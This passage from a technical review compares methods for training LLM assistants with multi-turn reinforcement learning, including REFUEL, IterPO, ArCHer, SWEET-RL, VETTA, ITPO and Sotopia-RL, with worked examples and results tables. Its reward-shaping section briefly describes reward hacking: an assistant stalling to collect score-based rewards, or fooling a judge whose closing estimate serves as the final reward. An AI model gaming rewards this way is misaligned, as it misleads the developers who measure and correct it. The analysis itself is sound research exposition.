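$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\,\eta Q(s,a)}}{Z(s)}.$$

The factor $Z(s)$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, would require a sum over every possible reply. It is the same for both replies in a pair, so taking logarithms and subtracting removes it:

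$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a' \mid s)}\right) = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

REFUEL adjusts the policy to minimize the squared error between the left side and the observed difference in final scores. In the example of the ambiguous request, asking succeeds 90% of the time and answering at once succeeds 70% of the time. In 27% of pairs, only asking succeeds, so the difference is +1. In 7%, only answering at once succeeds, so the difference is −1. In the other 66%, both succeed or both fail, so the difference is 0. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average, $0.27 - 0.07 = 0.2$, which is the true difference in Q-values.

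Like CollabLLM, REFUEL changes a reply and continues the conversation from the same point. Wu and colleagues therefore describe it inaccurately when they argue that earlier multi-turn methods, including REFUEL, learn only correlations between replies and outcomes, while CollabLLM tests what happens when a reply changes.

Gao and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as the assistant and the larger Llama-3.1-70B as the user, in dialogues of up to five turns. GPT-4 then compared the trained assistants' dialogues with those of the original 8B model on 500 test prompts. Besides looking ahead, REFUEL trains the assistant on conversations it helped generate, which may also help. In standard single-turn training, the assistant continues stored dialogues, which causes the mismatch in contexts that Bai and colleagues noticed at Anthropic.

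The baselines let readers separate the two advantages. REFUEL extends REBEL, a single-turn algorithm with the same kind of regression, and these are the average win rates of its versions against the original model:

| Source of the earlier replies in training | Only the last reply trained | Replies at any turn trained on the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Stored dialogues | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| The current policy | 54.2% | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

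Each change adds between two and three points, so about half of REFUEL's gain over standard single-turn training comes from training the model on conversations it generates itself. A developer could do this while still grading one reply at a time.

The benefit of looking ahead also depends on the turn:

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
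| REFUEL, after two rounds | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Last reply only, own conversations | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Last reply only, stored dialogues | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no further training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

The model trained on stored dialogues had the best first turn of the three trained models but fell below the original model by turn 4. REFUEL improved as conversations got longer. Compared with the version trained only on the last reply in its own conversations, REFUEL had the same win rate at turn 1, was almost five points ahead at turns 3 and 4, and was less than a point ahead at turn 5. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the pattern across turns is only suggestive.

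Gao and colleagues emphasise that their 8B model beat the 70B model in long dialogues. It led by about three to four points at turns 4 and 5, but the 70B model was ahead at turns 1 to 3 and on average.

In another experiment, Gao and colleagues took the user's questions from existing dialogues, so the assistant's replies couldn't change them. REFUEL still had a higher win rate than the last-reply version trained in its own conversations, at 82.8% against 80.2% on Anthropic's dialogues and 79.6% against 73.4% on the reasoning tasks used in the main experiment. This gain can't come from drawing better information out of the user. A plausible explanation is that good early replies help the assistant write better later ones, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that an assistant's own earlier replies can lower its later scores.

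In the same experiment, REBEL's win rate on the reasoning tasks was 34.4% when it looked ahead from stored dialogues, compared with 70.4% when it trained only the last reply. Crediting a reply for later consequences can therefore make an assistant much worse if the training conversations differ too much from the ones it will have. Gao and colleagues' theory similarly guarantees that REFUEL can compete with another policy only if REFUEL's own conversations cover the situations and replies that the other policy would produce.

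### Small models, familiar partners and a mixed follow-up

The assistants in these projects had between 770 million and 8 billion parameters, which is small for a modern assistant. The benefit of training on whole conversations could grow or shrink with model size. A stronger model makes better use of a user's clarification, so asking for one is more valuable. But it may also recognise an ambiguous request without special training, which would reduce the benefit.

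The choice of judge is also a concern. In Education Dialogue, Gemini Ultra supplied the training preferences and judged the final lessons, so a win means that a policy matched Gemini's preferences. REFUEL is better in this respect because it used a separate reward model for training and GPT-4 for judging. CollabLLM could use tests to check its code, but its cleanest ablation was on documents.

The multi-turn policies were also trained with the same simulated partners used to test them. Some of their advantage may come from learning how one particular model behaves, which wouldn't help with other users.

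A replication with a much larger assistant would address the question of size, but none seems to have appeared by October 2026. Training assistants by multi-turn reinforcement learning with simulated users is no longer unusual, and *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) cites five recent projects that do it. The closest follow-up to the three comparisons, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), used models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, even smaller than REFUEL's.

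Suh and colleagues used GRPO to train an assistant on one score per conversation, which two language models assigned after reading the whole transcript and the user's hidden goal. In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the trained assistant to the original in 58.1% of comparisons when the user simulator in training had learned from real users' messages. When the simulator was an ordinary language model instructed to act as the user, they preferred the trained assistant in 50.6%, which is no detectable improvement.

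Whether multi-turn training helps at all can therefore depend on the simulator. Neither comparison included an assistant that Suh and colleagues had trained on single replies, so we can't tell from these figures how much looking ahead added.

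## Can a learned value function work out what each reply contributed?

CollabLLM and REFUEL estimate a reply's value by having a simulated user continue the conversation, so their results depend on how realistic that user is. A developer can instead train a model on existing conversations, including ones with real people, to estimate a new reply's value without continuing the conversation. Shani and colleagues also train a critic of this kind, which predicts a reply's chance of winning a comparison. It is difficult to make these estimates accurate enough to rank replies.

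### One round of Iterative PPO

Jiang and colleagues use the learned Q-function as the reward in ordinary single-reply training. In November 2025, they called the method Iterative PPO and presented a theory and an algorithm but no experiments. The version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, is titled *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF* and adds tests in simulated sales conversations. In the current version, they call the method IterPO and test it on six kinds of negotiation.

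In one round on the running example, a company might deploy the assistant and log 400 conversations in which users want a shorter report. The assistant answers at once in 200 of them, of which 140 succeed, and asks a question in the other 200, of which 180 succeed. The company then fits a Q-model by minimising the squared error between its predictions and these outcomes. The best prediction for each reply is its average outcome, so the model learns 0.7 for answering at once and 0.9 for asking a question.

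The company then runs GRPO on the logged requests. If four of eight candidate replies answer at once and four ask, their average score is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so asking gets an advantage of +1 and answering at once gets −1. When GRPO used the actual outcomes of eight rollouts, the worse reply got the higher advantage in about one group in nine. The Q-model has averaged out the luck over 400 conversations, so asking gets the higher advantage in every group that contains both replies.

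Suppose the assistant now asks 90% of the time, and training on later points in the same logs has also improved its replies after the user clarifies, so that asking leads to success 95% of the time instead of 90%. Users then succeed in $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 92.5\%$ of conversations, up from 80%. The company deploys this version and starts the next round.

### Why the gains add up

The earlier argument for this method worked by replacing the old policy's replies, one at a time, with the new policy's. A short calculation proves the same result and also shows how large the gain is.

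Let $\pi$ be the old policy and $\pi'$ the new one, and consider a conversation that $\pi'$ writes. Under the old policy, the advantage of the reply $a_t$ is

$$A^\pi(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})\big] - V^\pi(s_t).$$

Multiply the advantage of each reply by $\gamma^{t-1}$ and add them up. The term $\gamma V^\pi(s_2)$ enters with a plus sign from the first reply and with a minus sign from the second, so it cancels. The same happens at every later point, and the value after the conversation ends is zero. Only the rewards and the value at the start are left:

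$$V^{\pi'}(s_1) - V^{\pi}(s_1) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} A^\pi(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

If the new policy's replies have an average $Q^\pi$ at least as high as the old policy's in every state, their average advantage is never negative. The sum can't be negative either, so the new policy is at least as good over the whole conversation.

In the example, the new policy's first reply has an average advantage of $0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.08$. The reply after the clarification gains 0.05 in the 90% of conversations where the assistant asks, which adds 0.045 on average. The sum is 0.125, equal to the rise from 80% to 92.5%.

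The Q-model also needs refitting because every advantage in the formula is defined relative to the old policy. If the company keeps training against the old Q-model, the theorem guarantees only that the result will be no worse than the original 80%, so it could fall below the 92.5% already reached. Jiang and colleagues therefore fit a new Q-model from scratch in each round, using only that round's conversations.

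### How accurate the Q-model has to be

The proof assumes exact Q-values. Jiang and colleagues also derive a version for a model whose error is at most $\epsilon$ for any reply:

$$V^{\pi'}(s_1) - V^{\pi}(s_1) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\, \mathrm{KL} - \delta - 2\epsilon\big]$$

KL measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty on that movement, and $\delta$ is how far the training falls short of the best policy for the estimated scores. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an error of 0.05, the last term alone allows a loss of 1.0, which is the full difference between success and failure. The experiments also use $\beta = 0$, in which case the bound limits how much worse the new policy can be but doesn't guarantee any improvement unless the Q-model is perfect.

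That is a worst case in which every error points in the most harmful direction. The model only has to rank good replies above bad ones. The true values of asking and of answering immediately differ by 0.2, so errors below 0.1 can't reverse their order. If two replies differ by 0.02, errors have to stay below 0.01 to guarantee the right order.

A developer can't easily judge this from how well the model predicts outcomes. In the original example, a model that ignores the reply and always predicts 0.8 has an average squared error of 0.16. A perfect Q-model has an error of 0.15, because most of the uncertainty comes from what happens later. The Q-model's entire benefit for training lies in that 6% reduction. A critic could predict outcomes well by recognising which requests are easy and still be useless for choosing between replies.

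### Six negotiations against a myopic version

In the six tests, the assistant negotiates in free text with a fixed language model. In Craigslist Negotiation, it sells an item to a buyer who has a private target price. Its reward is the sale price divided by the listing price, or zero if they make no deal, and doesn't account for the buyer's interests. In the other tests, the assistant negotiates how to split money, household objects or camping supplies, the details of a job offer, or the terms of a project.

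The assistant was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and an untrained copy of the same model played its partner. In each of four rounds, Jiang and colleagues logged 400 conversations and trained on them without simulating any further messages. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each extra turn reduces the final reward by 10%.

The comparison includes a myopic version of IterPO with the same settings except $\gamma = 0$. A reply earns credit only if it closes the deal itself or the partner's next message does. These are the average discounted rewards in new scenarios, with each method represented by its best round:

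| Test | Before training | Myopic version | ArCHer | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist Negotiation | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Ultimatum Game (splitting money) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Deal or No Deal (books, hats, balls) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| CaSiNo (camping supplies) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Job Interview | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Alliance Negotiation (project terms) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

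IterPO scores highest on five of the six tests, but the myopic version achieves about three fifths of IterPO's improvement, averaged over all six. The two are almost equal on Craigslist Negotiation, probably because there were few later messages to consider. By the last round of training, IterPO's seller closed deals after an average of one round of bargaining, down from 2.23.

Looking ahead helped more on Deal or No Deal and Alliance Negotiation, where it beat the myopic version by more than the variation between training runs. In one Deal or No Deal scenario, the untrained assistant and its partner talked for 11 turns without an agreement. After training, the assistant asked what the partner wanted, learned that it was mainly the hat, and proposed to keep the three books and one ball. The partner accepted, and each side got 8 of a possible 10 points.

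The gains didn't always last. On Alliance Negotiation, IterPO's score fell from 0.65 in its best round to 0.51 after the fourth round, only slightly above its score of 0.48 before training. Jiang and colleagues recommend keeping the best policy so far, which a company can do only if it keeps measuring outcomes.

IterPO's clear failure was on CaSiNo, where it scored 0.45 and a simpler method scored 0.54. The simpler method labels every reply in a conversation good or bad depending on whether the conversation ended in a deal. With a smaller assistant, Llama-3.2-3B, IterPO scored 0.06 and the simpler method 0.23. That assistant almost never reached a deal on CaSiNo before training, and Jiang and colleagues warn that IterPO needs some successes to learn from. But a lack of early successes can't fully explain the gap, because the simpler method started from the same assistant.

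### Two ways to label a reply

Jiang and colleagues fit the Q-model to Monte Carlo returns, meaning that the label for a reply is what actually happened in the rest of the conversation. Temporal-difference (TD) learning replaces most of that future with an estimate:

$$\text{Monte Carlo label} = G_t, \qquad \text{TD label} = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

In one version of the running example, users give a useful answer to the question 95% of the time, the assistant then succeeds 95% of the time, and all other conversations fail. The Monte Carlo label for asking is 1 or 0, with a variance of about 0.088. The TD label depends only on the user's next message. With an accurate $V$ and no discount, it is 0.95 after a useful answer and 0 otherwise, with a variance of about 0.043. A developer using TD labels therefore needs about half as many conversations for the same precision.

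However, $V$ is a learned estimate. If the estimated chance of success after a useful answer is 0.70 instead of 0.95, the TD labels for asking average $0.95 \times 0.70 = 0.665$, which is below the 0.70 for answering at once, so the assistant learns to stop asking. More conversations fix this only if they first correct $V$. Monte Carlo labels are noisier, but their average is right for the policy that generated the conversations.

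TD learning can also reuse old conversations. A Monte Carlo return from last month includes the effects of every later mistake last month's assistant made. A TD label uses only the user's next message from the log, and the developer can estimate the value of the rest of the conversation with an up-to-date $V$. The logged message is still usable because how a user responds to a given reply in a given conversation doesn't depend on which policy wrote the reply.

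Jiang and colleagues found that they didn't need temporal-difference (TD) learning for the negotiations they studied, which had at most ten messages after the opening one. They expect Monte Carlo estimates to be less reliable in very long or unpredictable conversations.

### ArCHer

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) uses TD learning to estimate values for whole replies. Earlier methods often treated each token as a separate action, so the final reward had to pass back through every token of every reply. In one of the paper's experiments, a token-level method took more than ten days to converge, while a simple method that imitates successful conversations took less than a day.

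ArCHer trains two models, $Q$ for a reply in context and $V$ for the context alone. It minimises

$$\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \bar V(s')\big)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \big(V(s) - \bar Q(s, a_\pi)\big)^2,$$

where $s'$ is the conversation after the user's next message and $a_\pi$ is a fresh reply from the current policy. $\bar V$ and $\bar Q$ are copies that change more slowly, so that each model has a fairly stable target. The fresh replies keep $V$ up to date even when the logged ones come from older versions of the assistant.

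A separate step trains the policy token by token within a single reply. The policy writes a reply, receives $Q - V$ as the reward at the end of that reply, and updates as in ordinary RLHF. This step needs no user because the value models replace the user in training.

Zhou and colleagues report that ArCHer needs about 100 times fewer interactions than methods like PPO, which discard conversations after each update. They tested models of up to 7 billion parameters. This reduction matters most when interactions are hard to collect, as with real users. It doesn't mean that training takes 100 times less computation, since ArCHer also has to train the value models.

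In the negotiation tests, ArCHer scored below IterPO except on CaSiNo. This doesn't cleanly compare TD with Monte Carlo learning, because Jiang and colleagues used a variant of ArCHer for stored data, which trains the policy by giving more weight to good logged replies and doesn't score new ones. Replacing ArCHer's small, fully trained critic with a frozen copy of the assistant's own language model and a small trainable output layer lowered its score in all six tests, even though IterPO's Q-model uses this design.

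### A critic that sees the answer

An assistant has to work out what the user wants, but the developer may already know this during training. In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give this information to the critic and hide it from the policy. They also built ColBench, a set of tasks in which an assistant works with a simulated person to make something.

In the programming tasks, the assistant gets a rough description of a Python function and has up to ten rounds to ask about the details. A language model that can see the reference code plays the user. It explains what the function should do but doesn't write code. At the end, the reward is 1 or 0, depending on ten hidden tests. In the design tasks, the assistant writes a web page, and the simulated user compares it with a reference page and describes the differences. The reward measures how visually similar the final page is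 to the reference.

A critic given the reference code can identify a question about empty inputs as useful because the code treats them as a special case. Without the code, the critic has to learn from many conversations that such questions tend to help.

It might seem that this critic would reward lucky guesses. Suppose that 70% of users want the shortened report for executives and 30% want it for engineers. The assistant's immediate answer always assumes executives, and asking succeeds 90% of the time with either group. If the policy picks each reply half the time, a critic that knows the audience sees the following:

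| Audience | Share of users | Success if the assistant answers at once | Success if it asks | Advantage of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 70% | 100% | 90% | −0.05 |
| Engineers | 30% | 0% | 90% | +0.45 |

When the audience is executives, the critic does reward the lucky guess. But the policy's input doesn't distinguish the two groups, so its updates average out to $0.7 \times (-0.05) + 0.3 \times 0.45 = +0.1$, the same advantage as before. The hidden information removes noise because the critic's estimates now account for the user's audience.

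SWEET-RL's critic learns from pairs of conversations about the same task, one more successful than the other. It gives each reply a score $A_\theta$, which depends on the conversation so far $o_t$, the reply $a_t$ and the hidden reference $c$, and training makes the better conversation's total higher:

$$P(\tau \succ \tau') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,S(\tau') - S(\tau)}}, \qquad S(\tau) = \sum_t A_\theta(o_t, a_t, c)$$

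The score comes from the average log-probability that a language model, given the reference, assigns to the reply's tokens. Zhou and colleagues chose this because a newly added output layer for values generalised poorly in their tests. They use the scores as per-reply rewards for the policy, without collecting new conversations. As in the method of Jia and colleagues, the training data constrain only each conversation's total score, so how that total is divided among replies depends on similar replies appearing in different combinations.

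SWEET-RL improved success on the programming tasks and win rates on the design tasks by 6 percentage points over other multi-turn methods. Llama-3.1-8B trained with it matched or slightly beat GPT-4o, a much stronger model at the time. The policy doesn't need the reference after training, but the developer needs one for every training task. The method therefore suits programming exercises and customer-service scripts better than the open-ended requests people make of a general assistant.

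### VETTA

SWEET-RL and the basic version of ArCHer give every token in a reply the same credit, even though a reply can contain both an excellent question and a pointless paragraph. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates values for replies and tokens together, using one critic with two output layers. The first layer predicts the return before each reply, and the second predicts it before each token.

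VETTA mixes Monte Carlo and TD learning through generalized advantage estimation, a standard part of PPO. For replies, it computes

$$\delta_k = r_k + \gamma V_{k+1} - V_k, \qquad A_k = \delta_k + \gamma\lambda A_{k+1}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is the TD label minus the current value. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate values cancel and it becomes the Monte Carlo return minus the current value. Chen and colleagues use 0.95 for replies and 1 for tokens. They then combine the two levels:

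$$A_{k,j} = A_k^{\text{reply}} + \alpha\big(A_{k,j}^{\text{token}} - \text{average token advantage in reply } k\big)$$

Suppose a reply has an advantage of 0.1 and its three tokens have advantages of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Subtracting the tokens' average of 0.3 leaves 0.2, 0 and −0.2. With $\alpha = 1$, adding the reply's advantage then gives 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. The average is still 0.1, but training discourages the last token. Adding the reply's advantage without first subtracting the average would have encouraged all three.

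The subtraction seems to matter. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 72.8% of the time with the combined advantage and 55.0% when the researchers simply added the levels. It succeeded 59.8% of the time with reply advantages alone and 67.4% with token advantages alone. However, it reached 68.0% with a critic that learned only reply values, so the combined advantage beats a good reply-level method by about five points.

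| Test | Assistant's size | VETTA's success rate | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores described in text) | 1.5B | 91.9% | 86.1% |
| ALFWorld | 7B | 95.5% | 94.3% |
| WebShop | 1.5B | 73.8% | 67.4% |
| WebShop | 7B | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| ScienceWorld (science tasks described in text) | 7B | 52.2% | 50.7% |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), sparse reward | 3B | 84.9% | 78.1% |
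| Sokoban, denser reward | 3B | 80.7% | 78.7% |

The gains with the 7B model are between 0.8 and 1.5 points. Chen and colleagues report the variation between three test runs of the same trained model on ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban, and they tested only once on ScienceWorld, so we don't know how much the results would change with a second training run. They also used different values of $\alpha$, from 0.25 to 3, for different tests. The larger gains with the smaller model are better evidence for the method.

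None of VETTA's tests has a conversation partner. The assistant acts on a game such as Sokoban, a simulated laboratory or a shopping site. ColBench and the six negotiations have partners, but language models play all of them. VETTA may work just as well in conversation, but a critic would have to predict how people react, such as whether a mistake makes them impatient, and these tests don't measure that.

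VETTA gives the most information about how much compute a critic needs. A critic as deep as the assistant, with 28 layers, took about a quarter of the training time on ALFWorld and WebShop. A critic with only the first two layers took about 4% and led to higher success rates. In the maths experiments of Singh and colleagues, finishing every solution several times to estimate credit used 91% of the generated tokens. IterPO's compute needs were also moderate, at 3 to 27 hours on two GPUs for four rounds. REFUEL, from Gao and colleagues, needs no critic but does need two finished conversations for every comparison.

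### Replies the assistant rarely tries

A critic that takes little compute to train can still be badly wrong about replies that rarely appear in the logs. Suppose ten unusual kinds of reply each succeed 60% of the time and each appear in four logged conversations. Any one kind has a $0.6^4$, or about 13%, chance of succeeding all four times, so the chance that at least one of the ten has a perfect record is 75%. If the critic uses the observed success rate as its estimate, it scores the reply at 1.0, above the 0.9 for asking a question, and training makes that kind of reply more common.

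Training pushes the policy toward replies that the Q-model scores highly, so the policy tends to favour replies whose scores are too high. *ArCHer* (Zhou et al.) describes this problem for training on stored conversations, where optimising directly against the Q-model often leads to severe overestimation. Collecting new conversations helps because, once the assistant uses the overrated reply often, the reply's success rate in the logs falls back toward 60% and the next Q-model gives it a lower score.

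Underestimates last longer than overestimates. If the assistant asked a question in only four conversations and was unlucky in two, the critic scores asking at 0.5. The assistant then asks even less, and the next batch may contain no questions. New conversations can't correct the estimate for a reply the assistant never tries, so the developer has to make the assistant try it occasionally.

Zhang therefore treats a critic's estimate as a prediction rather than a measurement of what a reply caused, unless someone has checked it against real continuations. With a user simulator, a developer could check it in a paired experiment, comparing the reply the critic prefers with an alternative at a few hundred points. If the preferred replies don't lead to more successes, the critic isn't ranking replies usefully. With real users, the developer would have to choose between the two replies at random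 and compare results across many people.

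## How else can the final score be divided among the replies?

Suppose a critic's estimate of the chance of success starts at 0.5, moves to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 after the assistant's first three replies, and ends at 1 after the fourth because the user got what they wanted. A developer could reward each reply with the new estimate or with the change in the estimate, and these options produce very different assistants even though their code is almost the same.

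### Scores and credits

The estimate after a reply is a score for how well the conversation seems to be going at that point. The reply's credit is the difference it made, measured by how much the estimate changed from before the reply to after it.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Credit | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 | 0.5 |

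The second reply halves the chance of success but still gets a positive reward from its score. Using scores as rewards also favours long conversations. An assistant that solves the problem in one reply collects 1, while the four-reply conversation collects 2.7 for the same result. If the assistant stalled for ten more replies with the score at 0.8, it would collect another 8. Both successful conversations earn 0.5 in credits, and stalling earns nothing.

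This works only if the developer keeps the negative credits. If only improvements earned a reward, the four-reply conversation would earn 0.8 and the direct one 0.5, so the assistant could earn more by making a mistake and then repairing it. Researchers who trained a bicycle-riding agent in the 1990s ran into this problem when they rewarded progress toward a goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

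A credit can still be misleading in a single conversation. The drop from 0.6 to 0.3 may come from a difficult requirement that the user would have mentioned anyway. Over many conversations, that kind of luck averages out.

### Why credits don't change the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a developer can add without changing the best policy. Their method, potential-based reward shaping, gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential at every step:

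$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a conversation with $T$ replies, the potentials in the middle cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

If the potential is zero once the conversation has ended, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains. The assistant's replies can't change where the conversation started, so every policy loses the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

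The credits in the example have this form, with no discount. The last reply receives the outcome reward of 1, and the potential falls from 0.8 to 0, so the credit for that reply is $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$.

According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the only requirement on the potential in tasks of finite length is that it be zero at the end. The estimates can be wrong and can even change during training. But if a developer uses a judge's closing estimate as the final potential rather than zero, a failed conversation that looks 90% successful earns a total of $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ instead of −0.5, so the assistant gains by fooling the judge.

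According to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, any change to the rewards other than this one or a simple rescaling may lead to a worse policy, unless the developer knows more about the task.

The guarantee applies to the return, not to the credit for a single reply. In the example, the credits from the second reply onward add up to $-0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.4$, which is the outcome minus the estimate before that reply. Myopic training would use only the −0.3 for that reply. This works if the estimates are accurate, because a reply's average credit then equals its advantage. But if the estimator wrongly lowers its estimate after clarifying questions, myopic training teaches the assistant to stop asking them, even though the rewards have the safe form.

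A developer can also estimate potentials without a critic. *PGPO* (2026) derives them from statistics on groups of rollouts that share a state. States rarely repeat exactly in free text, so *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the return from each state with returns from states that have similar wording. On household tasks described in text, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 70.3% of the time with ordinary GRPO, 85.2% with a method that matches identical states and 90.6% with the similarity-based method. Part of the gain comes from the extra weight this method gives to successes on hard tasks. Similar wording is a riskier guide in conversation, because two users can write nearly the same request and want different things.

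### Inferring credit from outcomes alone

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, obtain a reward for each reply without anyone grading replies. Their method, ITPO, trains a second language model $\pi_\phi$ alongside the assistant and compares it with a fixed reference model. The reward for reply $k$ is

$$\mathcal{R}_k = \beta \sum_{\text{tokens in reply } k} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token})}.$$

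The reward is positive if $\pi_\phi$ gives the reply a higher probability than the reference does. To train $\pi_\phi$, ITPO adds up the rewards in a conversation, converts the sum into a predicted chance of success, and adjusts $\pi_\phi$ until the predictions match the outcomes. Replies that keep appearing in successful conversations therefore become more probable under $\pi_\phi$. SWEET-RL's critic works in a similar way but also needs a reference solution.

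Wang and colleagues add up the token rewards in each reply because single-token rewards were erratic. In one tutoring conversation, words such as "with" and "please" got high rewards at some points in training and not at others. The ranking of whole replies settled much sooner.

The size of the rewards still drifts during training, so a second version, Norm-ITPO, uses them only to divide the outcome $R$:

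$$w_k = \frac{e^{\mathcal{R}_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{\mathcal{R}_j/\eta}}, \qquad \tilde r_k = w_k R$$

With $\eta = 1$ and rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the three replies get 67%, 24% and 9% of the outcome. A very small $\eta$ gives nearly all of the outcome to one reply, and a very large $\eta$ divides it equally.

If a fixed reward is divided among the replies, an outcome of 0 gives every reply 0, so the shares can't show which reply caused the failure. Dividing the reward can also discourage extra replies, even useful ones. In the running example of the ambiguous request, answering at once succeeds 70% of the time and that reply keeps the whole reward, for an average of 0.7. Asking first succeeds 90% of the time, but the question has to share the reward with the answer that follows. The versions of ITPO without a critic train each reply only on its own share, so the question would need more than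 about 78% of the credit to average more than 0.7. With a critic, the question's advantage also includes the later share.

Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter assistant on three tasks with a simulated user. In tutoring, a student reveals a maths problem bit by bit. In writing, the user guides the assistant toward a hidden article. In the medical task, a patient describes symptoms, and a language model scores the diagnosis and advice. These are the results with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others:

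| How replies got credit | Tutoring, correct answers (%) | Writing, similarity to the article (BLEU) | Medical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcome for every reply | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Random split | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| Split by a language model | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| ITPO | 29.1 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
| Norm-ITPO | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

Norm-ITPO did best on all three tasks. Wang and colleagues emphasise gains of 34.4%, 12.0% and 8.0% over the shared outcome. These are relative gains on a combined score that also penalises length. Going by their results, the penalty is 5 points per 1,000 tokens, ten times the rate they state. In tutoring, more than half the gain in the combined score came from shorter replies. In writing, the assistant's text more than doubled in length, so the combined score understates how much closer the documents came to the originals.

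The size of the benefit also depends on the algorithm. With GRPO, Norm-ITPO's gain on the combined writing score was only 1.6%. On tutoring, a random split beat both the language model and plain ITPO, so score differences of about a point there probably mean little.

Three experts agreed on the best and worst reply in each of 32 conversations, as a check on the credits. ITPO matched 47 of these 64 choices and Norm-ITPO matched 48, while chance would give about 16. So the method learns something sensible from outcomes alone. But the check doesn't establish what each reply caused, because the experts judged the quality of the replies and nobody continued the conversations from different ones.

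Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro matched 58 of the experts' choices. The training comparison used a much smaller language model, Qwen2.5-14B, to divide the final score among the replies, so it remains unclear whether a stronger judge would have beaten ITPO.

### A language model as the judge of credit

*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) did use a stronger judge, GPT-4o, on role-played social situations such as negotiations. Each of two characters has a private goal. After the conversation, GPT-4o scores how far a character got toward that goal and estimates, from 0 to 1, how much each utterance contributed. Multiplying the two numbers gives the utterance's label. Yu and colleagues then train a reward model to predict these labels from the dialogue so far, and use it in single-turn GRPO.

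IterPO's labels are the returns that actually followed each reply, while Sotopia-RL's are GPT-4o's opinion of what helped.

Yu and colleagues compared four ways to assign the credit, using a 7-billion-parameter model on 14 difficult scenarios. Before reinforcement learning, the model's average goal score was 6.76 out of 10.

| Credit for each utterance | Goal score after training |
|---|---|
| The full score for every utterance | 5.61 |
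| The full score for one utterance, nothing for the rest | 6.64 |
| Shares that add up to the full score | 6.74 |
| A separate weight from 0 to 1 for each utterance | 7.21 |

Only the separate weights improved on the starting model. They don't lower the reward for a helpful reply when another reply also helps, so they avoid the penalty on extra replies that comes from dividing a fixed amount.

It's less clear that tracing the goal was what mattered. Training with credit for maintaining the relationship but not for the goal produced a goal score of 7.24. Giving credit for both, and for learning new information, raised it to 7.81.

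Yu and colleagues also tested whether the judge needs to see how the conversation ends. The score of 7.81 came from labels that GPT-4o assigned after the conversation had ended. When the labels were based only on the dialogue so far, the score was 6.69, slightly below the starting model's. This supports the argument that a rater can't foresee a reply's consequences. However, Shani and colleagues found no detectable benefit when they showed a judge the rest of a lesson. One difference is that their judge compared two replies using one continuation of each, while GPT-4o assessed the role of every utterance in a conversation.

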